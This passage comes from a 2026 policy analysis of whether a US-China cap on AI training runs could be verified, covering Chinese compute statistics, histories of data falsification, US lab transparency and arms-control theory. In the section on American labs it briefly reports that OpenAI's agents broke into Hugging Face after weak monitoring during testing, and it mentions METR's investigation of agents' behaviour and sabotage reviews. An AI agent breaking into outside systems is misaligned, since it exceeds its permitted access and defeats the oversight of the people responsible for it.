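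Better networks could make scattered chips more useful. China Unicom says it has trained models across regions on different types of chip in large-scale commercial use, but it doesn't say how large the models were. The delay between China Mobile's computing nodes is up to 12 milliseconds on average, thousands of times longer than between neighbouring chips in a cluster. A training run spread across the country would therefore need a method that rarely requires distant chips to communicate.

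For now, the state would probably have to involve Alibaba, ByteDance or another big private owner in a secret run of this size. That would involve more people and leave more missing capacity to explain. State ownership of the telecoms is more useful for stopping such a run than for hiding it. That could change as the network grows, because the example run would take 13% of China's official AI compute today but only 3% if the country reaches 9,800 EFLOPS in 2030.

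A small training run is already easy to hide. China Mobile has several clusters of more than 10,000 processors, according to The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026). If each processor were about a third as powerful as an H100, like Huawei's older 910B, one of these clusters could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft agreement in about nine days. The job would look like any other customer's from outside. If a company had rented the cluster to break the rules, Beijing could find the job in the operator's records. If the state had ordered the run, foreigners would need to see those records and compare them with electricity meters at the site, because a cluster recorded as idle shouldn't be drawing full power.

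## How far official Chinese figures on compute can be trusted

An agreement to limit AI would probably begin with each country declaring its chips and data centres. China has never made such a declaration, but it publishes a national compute total several times a year. Researchers have also spent decades checking its figures on growth, coal and pollution, and their findings give some idea of how a declaration might be inaccurate.

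### The latest totals

China had 2,592 EFLOPS of "intelligent" compute at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier, according to an industry ministry official quoted in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026). Other official bodies publish their own totals, which don't always match.

| Date | Industry ministry (EFLOPS) | Other official figures (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | |
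| Mid-2025 | about 790 | 780 |
| End of 2025 | | 1,590 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1,880 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2,400 |
| July 2026 | | 2,450 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | |

The 2024 figure comes from the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). The ministry's mid-2025 figure is derived from the growth rate China Daily reported a year later, and the other mid-2025 figure is from Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). Global Times gave the total for the end of 2025. The two March figures come from The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) and CGTN (2026). The higher June figure is from the National Institute of Data Development, as reported by Internet Info Agency (2026), and the July figure is from the National Data Administration, as reported by 高 and 向 (2026) in *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*.

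The two counts for June differ by 215 EFLOPS, or about 217,000 H100s if both use half precision. That is three-quarters of the number of chips in the forbidden training run from the earlier example. The two bodies may count different machines, so the gap doesn't prove that either lied. But a declaration with that much uncertainty would be a poor basis for finding a covert project.

### What the totals count

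"Intelligent" compute means compute for AI. The *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), from the industry ministry's think tank CAICT, separates it from compute on ordinary servers and supercomputers. The category covers graphics chips and other accelerators, whether they train models or only run them.

CAICT estimated the world's total by multiplying the number of AI chips sold in each of the past six years by the average speed of that year's chips, then adding up the results. If it used the same method for China, its figure included chips that had been sold but not yet installed, and probably missed smuggled ones. CAICT put China's intelligent compute at more than 54 EFLOPS in 2020, and the ministry put it at 90 at the end of 2024. That implies growth of less than 70% in four years that included the launch of ChatGPT, so the two figures almost certainly measure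 different things.

Data centres now also report to the government directly. In a 2026 notice, Shanghai's data bureau invited owners of compute to join the city's platform, where they would have to report the type and amount they had. Joining seems to have been voluntary.

The national monitoring platform's share of total compute fell from 73% in March, based on figures in CGTN, to 59% in July, based on those in 高 and 向, even as officials were announcing progress on nationwide monitoring. The rest must come from other sources, such as companies' own reports or sales estimates, but officials don't specify which in the announcements.

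### How many chips is an EFLOPS?

An EFLOPS figure means little without its numerical precision, which is the number of binary digits a computer uses for each number. Half precision (FP16) uses 16 and is enough for most AI training. Single precision (FP32) uses 32, and AI chips are much slower at it. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second at half precision and 67 trillion at ordinary single precision, so one EFLOPS equals:

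- 10¹⁸ ÷ (989 × 10¹²), or about 1,000 H100s, at half precision
- 10¹⁸ ÷ (67 × 10¹²), or about 15,000 H100s, at single precision

The ministry's September announcement did not specify a precision. Its figures are even harder to interpret because Nvidia advertises a second half-precision speed, twice as high, which a chip reaches only when it can skip half the numbers in a calculation because they are zeros.

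| Reading of 2,592 EFLOPS | H100s |
|---|---|
| Half precision, normal speed | 2.6 million |
| Half precision, Nvidia's doubled speed | 1.3 million |
| Single precision | 39 million |

The last reading is impossible, since the world has only about 20 million H100-equivalents. The ministry's March total also matches the figure CGTN labels FP16, or half precision. So the ministry almost certainly uses half precision now, though it could still use the doubled speeds for some chips.

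It probably used single precision for its 2024 figure. No country could have increased its AI compute almost ninefold in the following six months, but a change of unit could have raised the reported figure that much. The increase was smaller than fifteenfold because China has a mixture of chips. Nvidia's older V100, for example, is about eight times faster at half precision than at single precision, and the H20 is three to four times faster.

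Confusion over units can make ordinary data centres look like hidden compute. The Star reported that some experts see a "dark pool" of Chinese compute, because the March total was more than 6,000 times what China had on the Top500 list of supercomputers. That list uses double precision, which is slower still, and includes only machines whose owners submit results. Converting the Chinese total to the list's standard would cut it to between 120 and 230 EFLOPS. Most of that would be in commercial data centres whose owners had never submitted results. Chinese institutions had also stopped submitting their most advanced machines by 2023, so the list is little use for finding hidden ones.

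An agreement could avoid these problems by asking for the number of chips of each model instead of a total in EFLOPS.

### Official totals and outside estimates

At half precision, the official total for the end of 2025 equals about 1.6 million H100s, while Epoch AI's work implies about two million. The figures are reasonably close, given how uncertain Epoch is about smuggling.

ChinaTalk's central estimates for chips inside China add up to about 1.8 million, well below the 2.6 million implied by September's official total. But if smuggling were at the top of ChinaTalk's range, its estimate would rise to almost 2.7 million. Timing may also explain some of the difference, since the official total grew by 19% between June and September.

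That growth is harder to explain. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the official total rose by about 1,000 EFLOPS, equivalent to a million H100s. Wing, the venture capital firm, thinks Huawei can make the equivalent of at most 230,000 H100s in all of 2026, and Huawei has supplied more than three-quarters of China's home-designed compute. On those figures, home-designed chips would have added at most about 300,000 H100-equivalents, so some 700,000 would have had to come from abroad in nine months. That is slightly more than Epoch thinks smugglers brought in up to the end of 2025, and for much of the nine months Beijing was discouraging companies from buying foreign chips legally.

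Officials may have started counting machines that already existed, counted some twice, or included many weak chips that foreign analysts ignore. Or the foreign estimates may be far too low. Washington would need to know which explanation is right before signing any agreement, because if the foreign estimates are too low, it has lost track of hundreds of thousands of chips.

### Why a city might exaggerate

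Local officials have reason to report more compute than they have. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued by the industry ministry (MIIT) and five other bodies, set a national target of more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, 35% of it for AI. Chongqing's city government wants 100 EFLOPS of AI compute available by 2027. Hohhot aims to become a "world compute valley", according to 廉. The ministry's plan also calls for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where less than half the rack space is in use, which gives officials there a reason to report idle equipment as busy.

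Local GDP figures show how targets can distort statistics. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares the total GDP that provinces reported with the national figure. The provinces' total was 4% to 6% below the national figure in the mid-1990s and about 5% above it after 2006, with the excess coming entirely from industry. Local statisticians formally belong to the National Bureau of Statistics, but local governments pay and promote them, and judge their own officials partly on growth and investment.

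The national bureau knows about this bias and corrects for it with censuses, tax records and other data. Chen and colleagues tested its corrections in two ways. They replaced official growth in industry, construction and trade with growth in value-added tax receipts, which companies have little reason to exaggerate. They also measured how local GDP moved with night lights, electricity use, rail freight, tax revenue and foreign trade before 2008, and used that relationship to predict GDP afterwards. Both methods suggested that the corrections were roughly right until 2007 or 2008 and too small after that. Their main estimate is that growth between 2010 and 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points a year below the official rate.

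Some local governments have admitted inflating their statistics. In 2018 Inner Mongolia, the region around Hohhot, said that about 40% of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 didn't exist. This doesn't show that Hohhot overstates its computing capacity, but a foreign inspector would want to see the computers. Even a 5% exaggeration of September's national total would add about 130,000 nonexistent H100s to a declaration.

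### Does the centre falsify too?

The evidence on national figures is more divided. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017) compares countries' official growth with satellite measurements of their lights at night, which governments can't easily fake. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the results, which cover 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, autocracies overstated yearly growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 2% would appear as 2.7%. This is an average for autocracies, so it can't show whether China exaggerates its growth, or by how much.

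Other economists think China's growth figures are roughly right, or even too low. In 2017, Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin used night lights to decide how much weight to give electricity, rail freight and bank lending as signs of Chinese growth. Their estimates for the years after the financial crisis were above the official rate. John Fernald, Eric Hsu and Mark Spiegel checked Chinese data against other countries' recorded exports to China. They found that Chinese statistics had come to track the economy's ups and downs more closely, although the GDP figures had been suspiciously smooth since 2013.

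These disagreements show how hard it is to detect a false national average. Researchers start with the same data on lights and freight but reach opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about how an economy uses them as it shifts from factories to services. Chips should be easier to check because they are physical objects that inspectors can count.

Errors in GDP figures are also mostly overstatements, while a government hiding a training run would report too few chips. Evidence that officials exaggerate growth is therefore little help in judging whether they would conceal computers. The official coal and Covid figures are closer comparisons because both were too low.

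In 2015 China raised its figures for past coal use by as much as 17% a year. The revision for 2012 alone added about 600 million tonnes, more than 70% of what the United States burned annually. A national economic census had found coal use that earlier surveys missed, much of it at small companies. The undercount seems more likely to have been a mistake than a deception, because Beijing published the correction at an embarrassing time, shortly before the Paris climate conference. Even an honest Chinese declaration of compute might similarly miss many small data centres.

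The Covid figures are more troubling. After dropping its lockdown policy in December 2022, China at first counted only deaths from respiratory failure. In January it reported about 60,000 hospital deaths over five weeks. Hong Xiao and colleagues later used university obituaries and internet searches to estimate 1.87 million excess deaths among people over 30 in the two months after the policy ended. The hospital figure could have been accurate and still left out most of the dead. A declaration limited to "commercial" data centres could mislead in the same way, even if every entry were true.

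### The air monitors

The clearest evidence of local officials falsifying figures and Beijing stopping them comes from air pollution data. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) studies what happened when machines began sending readings straight to the central government.

Before China automated its air-quality monitoring, city environmental bureaus collected the readings and passed them on without outside checks. They could leave out smoggy hours or write down a lower number. In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing began publishing its own hourly readings, which typically showed worse pollution than the official ones, and the public began to doubt the government's figures. The central government then ordered cities to automate their monitoring in three waves between 2013 and 2014.

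The study covers 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities. It focuses on PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, because the stations kept the same PM10 instruments and changed only how they reported the results. Greenstone and colleagues compared readings just before and after each city's switch to automated reporting, allowing for weather and season. Reported PM10 rose immediately by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after automation. Satellite measurements of haze and readings at American consulates showed no such jump, so the increase came from the change in reporting rather than from dirtier air.

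The jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in 84 cities that waited for the official deadline to switch, so cities choosing convenient dates could not explain it. Stricter rules on how many hours a station had to record each day could not explain it either. Reported pollution also stayed higher over the following year.

Of the 74 cities with good enough data to examine individually, 33 showed a clear jump, so not every city cheated. Poorer and more polluted cities were more likely to have under-reported their pollution. The cheating also followed officials' incentives. Beijing judged cities by an index that depended on PM10 more than 90% of the time, while the two other pollutants that stations already measured showed little or no jump.

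But automation didn't end the cheating. Officials sprayed water near sensors, and some in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into them. In 2016 Beijing took the stations away from the cities and hired six private companies to run them. Fisman, Wang and Ye found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) that cities responded by giving other business to the company that monitored them. The probability of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After a city signed one, its reported pollution fell, but satellite measurements didn't change. The city also took fewer actions over air pollution against firms near the stations.

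Contracts increased only in cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in cities that signed these contracts, collusion undid 65% to 130% of the improvement the private companies had brought. A company auditing data centres for an AI agreement should therefore have no other business with the city that hosts them.

Beijing could probably use automatic reporting to stop cities from lying about chips, as it did with smog. But it fixed the pollution data because it wanted cleaner air. Sending every reading straight to the centre moves control of the figures from cities to the central government. If Beijing itself were hiding a training run, such a system could make its false figures more consistent.

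### Figures that disappear

A government can also stop publishing figures, as China did with youth unemployment in 2023. Five months later it resumed publication with a method that left out students, which produced a much lower number. The Wall Street Journal reported that by 2025 officials had stopped publishing hundreds of data series that researchers and investors once used, including some on land sales and foreign investment.

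Foreigners have also lost access to records about companies and research. In 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut foreign universities off from some of its collections. Around the same time Wind, a financial data provider, restricted foreign customers' access to company registration records. The government's procurement database used to show nearly all contracts back to 2015, but since 2024 it has shown the public only the last three years, according to Fisman and colleagues. An analyst who starts looking for a hidden data centre today can no longer use it to find chips that a state body bought in 2022.

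None of this shows that Beijing is hiding AI projects. Bad economic news would explain most of the missing data series, and Beijing now publishes its compute totals more often. If it stopped publishing them soon after signing a limit on AI, that would be a reason to ask why, though Beijing could say it was protecting national security.

### Which checks catch which falsehoods

| Problem | Effect on the declared number of chips | Best checks |
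|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Too high or too low | Lists by chip model, a repeat count |
| Local exaggeration | Too high | Visits to declared sites, electricity bills, delivery records |
| Central concealment | Too low | Chip factories' output, foreign sales records, satellites, informants |
| Silence | No figure | Trading partners' records, the date when a series stopped |

Visits to declared sites are the easiest check to arrange. China has 52 AI computing facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators each, according to the Digital China Summit (2026), so inspectors could visit all of them within a few months. They would catch a city that had reported chips it didn't have, but they would miss any site that Beijing had left off the list.

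Electricity data can help with both problems. Shanghai's energy inspections cover computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026). At the official 2.5 kilowatts per rack, 800 racks use 2 megawatts, enough for about 1,400 H100s. A site that used too little power for its declared chips would suggest exaggeration, and a large unexplained electricity user might be an undeclared site. But the inspectors work for the Chinese state, so foreigners would need the original meter readings.

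National rack totals are much less useful. China had 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025, enough to power about 24 million H100s. Most of the racks hold ordinary servers, and a covert project could easily go unnoticed among them.

Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy (2022) that autocracies avoid inflating figures that others can check, such as foreign trade, and exaggerate government spending and public investment instead. This suggests that China would have the most reason to be accurate when declaring chips that appear in Nvidia's sales records, and the least when declaring smuggled chips and those that Huawei delivers to state customers.

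The totals that China publishes now could also help check what it declares later under a limit. With no limit in force, Beijing has less reason to understate its compute than it would after signing one. If it had claimed the equivalent of 2.6 million H100s and then declared 1.5 million, it would have to explain the difference. It could say that the earlier total used different units or that cities had exaggerated, and either explanation might be true. Washington could weaken the first explanation by asking Beijing, before negotiations begin, to state the numerical precision and method it used to calculate its totals.

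The second excuse is harder to deal with. Suppose a city declares 10,000 chips and inspectors find 8,000. The other 2,000 may never have existed, or someone may have moved them to a covert project. The manufacturer's delivery records could settle the matter, because they would have no serial numbers for chips that never existed. Without those records, the more cities exaggerate, the more real chips Beijing could remove from declared sites and claim had never existed.

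## How the United States and China compare on openness and enforceability

An agreement would require the United States to declare its chips too, and Beijing would want to check them. The common assumption that American labs are easier to watch and Chinese labs easier to command is partly right. It implies that Washington would struggle to enforce an agreement and that China's compliance would be hard to verify. But in 2026 Washington commanded its labs more forcefully than that assumption would suggest, and one leading American lab dismissed researchers in a dispute over their contacts with outside evaluators.

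### What outsiders can learn about American labs

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta sell shares to the public, so they have to publish audited accounts, and investors can sue them for misleading statements. The accounts show how much each company spends on equipment and buildings, though not how much computing goes into any one model. Lawsuits can uncover more, because American courts can order a company to hand over internal emails.

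Journalists can uncover information that companies leave out. The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of the newest models in testing, months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it replied in August to a congressman's questions about its security, according to a letter from lawmakers described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

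California's SB 53 requires large developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a safety policy and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who work on the risk of such incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to their managers or to state or federal authorities. New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. A foreign government would get only partial information from California's law, which keeps incident reports out of public records and doesn't make developers publish the size of their training runs.

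The state laws also may not last. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, Trump signed an order in December 2025 on overriding state AI laws. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues that passing transparency laws first and binding ones later is too slow if powerful AI is only a year or two away, as Amodei has estimated.

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, an outside team with continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Such a team could notice a forbidden training run while it was still going on, whereas accounts and lawsuits would rarely reveal one that early.

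OpenAI has allowed more limited access. After the Hugging Face incident, it let three investigators working for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spend six days on its premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact the report, although METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. All this access depends on the companies' consent, so a company planning to break a limit could withdraw it, though doing so would itself be a warning.

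### The OpenAI dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and of breaking its rules on sensitive information, but denied punishing them for speaking out. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

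Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators METR had sent to OpenAI. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what was in the messages. OpenAI may have had a good reason to object to conversations that it could not later examine. But its staff have seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute about contact with outsiders, and the researchers themselves fear that this has discouraged open disagreement. California's whistleblower protection may not help an employee in the same position, because it covers reports to managers and public authorities, not to a nonprofit.

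The case also shows how quickly such disputes become public in the United States. The researchers published an account, and within three weeks 20 House Democrats had sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions about the dismissals and the company's security. A researcher dismissed by a Chinese lab would risk much more by publishing an account, because of China's secrecy laws. American openness therefore looks less dependable than is commonly claimed, but still greater than China's.

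### Classified work in America

Openness about companies does much less to expose a breach by the US government. An engineer who revealed a classified training run could go to prison, and the company might be forbidden to mention the run.

In 2007 Yahoo refused to comply with secret US government demands for customers' data and challenged them before a court that meets in secret. It lost, and the government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day for not complying. The public learned the details in 2014, after the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden exposed the wider surveillance programme. So an American company can resist a secret order in a way that a Chinese company probably couldn't, but foreigners may not hear about it for years.

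Washington is also making some of its AI policy in secret. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are powerful enough to need special handling. Chinese officials could not check whether the director applied the same standard to a model built for the American government.

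### What Chinese labs publish

Chinese labs are more open with their finished models than their American rivals are. Most let anyone download their models, while OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders use their best models but not download them.

Chinese technical papers can be very detailed too. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, from December 2024, gives enough information to estimate the size of the training run. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), and DeepSeek says it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is:

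6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek also says that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. For both figures to be true, the chips would have run at about a third of their peak half-precision speed, which is realistic.

Anyone can check the number of parameters by examining the model, but outsiders have to rely on DeepSeek for the number of training tokens and chip hours. A company that wanted to conceal a larger run could understate both by the same proportion, and the two figures would still be consistent with each other. DeepSeek's cost estimate for V3, about $5.6 million, also leaves out the research and experiments before the final run, as DeepSeek acknowledges in its report.

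Open models and papers don't reveal what a lab keeps to itself. Chinese analysts have the same problem with American labs, and can't even examine the finished models. To verify a cap on training, negotiators would need America's openness about companies more than China's openness about models.

### Why Washington might struggle to enforce a limit

No federal law gives the US government a general power to limit AI training or license new models. The June order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing of models. That month Amodei called for compulsory testing and a power to block unsafe releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described his proposals as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

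A president could try to impose a cap under emergency powers, but companies could ask a court to block it. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. If a developer got a court to suspend a cap for 100 days, it could finish the forbidden training run from the earlier example.

Companies that slow down without a government order face a different legal risk, an antitrust lawsuit. On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei proposed his slowdown, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they want to represent subscribers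 nationwide. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition.

The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement and did not merely share an opinion. They also say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Antitrust law is therefore mainly an obstacle to a voluntary slowdown, since companies that obeyed a cap set by Congress would not be conspiring. But until Congress sets one, voluntary coordination is one of the few ways to slow the labs down.

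Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver to let companies have some conversations about safety. Altman said they could start without one. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who has often criticised technology companies, said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

A new president can also undo what the last one did. In 2023 Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a tenth of the invented cap. Trump revoked that order, the closest thing to a registration rule the United States has had, on his first day back in office. Four months later his administration said it would also rescind Biden's rules on exporting advanced chips and models. Even the June order came only after the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

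China's policies change too, as its retreat from the campaign against technology companies showed. The important difference for verification is that Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rule in public, whereas Washington might not notice if Beijing quietly told its regulators to stop enforcing a cap.

### How Washington restricted models in 2026

Ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing power, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two of the world's most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5, which it had just released. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a directive on 12 June barring every foreign national from using the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreigners from Americans, so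 it switched both models off for everyone.

The directive came from the Commerce Department, which normally applies export controls to goods such as chips. A company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models for hacking. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It obeyed the directive and said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair process set out in law.

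Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note from an international law firm, explains why the order was new:

- The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology.
- It treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one.
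- It relied partly on rules about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to restrict foreigners everywhere.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to cancel the directive, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Fable 5 was available to customers again the next day.

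The government was gentler with OpenAI. In late June two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI said this wasn't how it preferred to release models, but it complied, and about 20 government-approved companies got access first. The general release followed on 9 July, after more government testing. A White House official insisted that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

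OpenAI made that decision two weeks after the US government forced a competitor to withdraw its best models, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. Angela Zhang describes Chinese companies reading their leadership's signals similarly. Hogue-Spears points out that China had at least published its requirements for releasing a model, while the US government improvised its own within a month.

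Washington also got results much faster than Beijing, which took more than seven months to reverse the sale of Manus. The comparison is slightly unfair to Beijing, because switching off a model is easier than separating two merged businesses. But the directive shows that American officials can command an AI company without years of legislation and lawsuits.

It is weaker evidence that they could enforce a cap on training. Both restrictions applied to models that the companies had already trained, and neither stopped work on the next one. The ban on foreign employees comes closest to such a cap, because a lab that had to exclude all its foreign researchers from an unfinished model might be unable to complete it. The order lasted only 18 days, so nobody knows whether it would have survived a long court challenge.

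The way Washington used this power would also worry a treaty partner, because a government that can restrict one lab by private letter can also choose not to restrict a lab it favours. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department sends such orders privately and had not published this one. It became public because Anthropic announced it. Some people suspected that the government had singled the company out, since the Department of War had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February.

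### Enough openness, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that two rivals can agree to limit arms only if monitoring meets two requirements. It must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much about a country's other weaknesses that its rival would rather exploit them than keep the agreement. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the two countries will not reach an agreement, even one that would leave both better off.

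Their model has one country that might secretly build a weapon and another that watches it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first country will comply if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that cheating succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other country detects the attempt. S is the largest reward the agreement can offer for compliance, G is the gain from a successful weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheater expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

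Suppose S is 10, G is 20 and k is 1 (all invented values). If cheating has a 20% chance of success in each period, the other country needs only a 12.5% chance of detecting it to make cheating unattractive. If the chance of success rises to 50%, the chance of detection must rise to 80%. This is a problem for limits on AI because a training run can be over in 100 days.

The model also assumes that everyone finds out as soon as the weapon exists. A government could hide an AI system it had trained in secret, so monitoring might have to be even better.

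The second requirement explains why some countries refuse inspections even when they have no violations to hide. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because Saddam Hussein thought the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have shown how weak its forces were. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

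Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be easier in a country with a free press and civilian-owned sites than in one with a secretive government and military-owned sites. This contrast only partly fits America and China, because Alibaba and DeepSeek are also civilian firms, and inspectors who read electricity meters and chip serial numbers there would learn few state secrets. Inspections would be riskier for Beijing at military sites, or at a state telecoms company that serves the army and ordinary customers from the same building. The Party might also fear, as Saddam did, that inspectors would recruit informants.

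Inspectors who count chips are less of a risk to the United States than to China, because outsiders already know a good deal about the largest American data centres. Access to the labs themselves would be riskier for the United States than for China, because American companies lead and much of their lead consists of training methods that a visitor could remember and take home. If Anthropic gave a Chinese evaluator the employee-like access it has offered to groups such as METR, those methods might leak. American evaluators would be safer, but Beijing would have little reason to trust them.

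Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that a technology is hardest to limit by agreement when its military and civilian uses look alike and it is deeply embedded in both the armed forces and the economy. AI meets both conditions. By their reasoning, a limit on very large training runs, which governments can partly monitor from outside, would be more workable than a ban on small experiments, which would require foreigners to watch researchers at work.

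The theory treats each country as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out breaches by firms. A comparison of the United States and China has to count breaches by firms as well as by governments.

### Counting both kinds of breach

Suppose China and the United States each sign a cap on training. Every percentage in this example is invented. At most one breach occurs in each country during the agreement, by either a firm or the state, so the chances of the two can be added together. A breach is "detected" if the other country finds out about it.

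In the example, Chinese firms fear Beijing, so they rarely cheat. American firms cheat more often but are easier to catch. The two governments are equally likely to cheat, but China's hides it better.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach by a firm | 2% | 15% |
| Share of those breaches detected | 50% | 80% |
| **Undetected breach by a firm** | **1%** | **3%** |
| Chance of a breach by the state | 10% | 10% |
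| Share of those breaches detected | 40% | 70% |
| **Undetected breach by the state** | **6%** | **3%** |
| **Total undetected** | **7%** | **6%** |
| **Total if inspectors detect 90% of state breaches** | **2%** | **4%** |

Without inspections, China is slightly more likely than the United States to get away with a breach. Its control over firms keeps their undetected breaches down to 1%, but its secrecy leaves a 6% chance of a hidden breach by the state.

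Inspections that detect 90% of state breaches reduce the risk of an undetected state breach to 1% in both countries. China's total risk falls by five percentage points and America's by only two, because American state breaches were already easier to detect. The risk from firms remains 1% in China and 3% in the United States, so China's total, which was higher than America's without inspections, is now lower.

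The reversal depends on inspectors being equally good in both countries. If they detected 90% of American state breaches but only 70% of Chinese ones, the total risk would be 4% in each country. If they detected less than 70% of the Chinese breaches, China would still be the greater risk. Inspectors would therefore need access to military sites and state telecoms companies, where Beijing would be least willing to let them in.

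Sceptics such as Chris McGuire would object to giving both states the same 10% chance of cheating. If China's chance were 30%, its total would be 19% without inspections and 4% with them, the same as America's. Good inspections would make the disagreement over Beijing's motives less important, but not irrelevant.

America's total depends mostly on its firms. If more disputes like the one at OpenAI frightened employees into silence, and the share of firms' breaches detected fell from 80% to 60%, America's total without inspections would rise from 6% to 9%, above China's. If a strong law from Congress cut the chance of a breach by a firm from 15% to 5%, America's total would be 4% without inspections and 2% with them. China would no longer have an advantage, even with good inspectors.

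As with the search for a secret programme, a government that has found nothing should set aside the cases in which it would have detected a breach. Without inspections, there is a hidden breach in 7 of the 95 remaining cases for China and 6 of the 81 for the United States, about 7.4% for each. The two governments would have almost equal reason to suspect each other, although American breaches would be more than twice as common.
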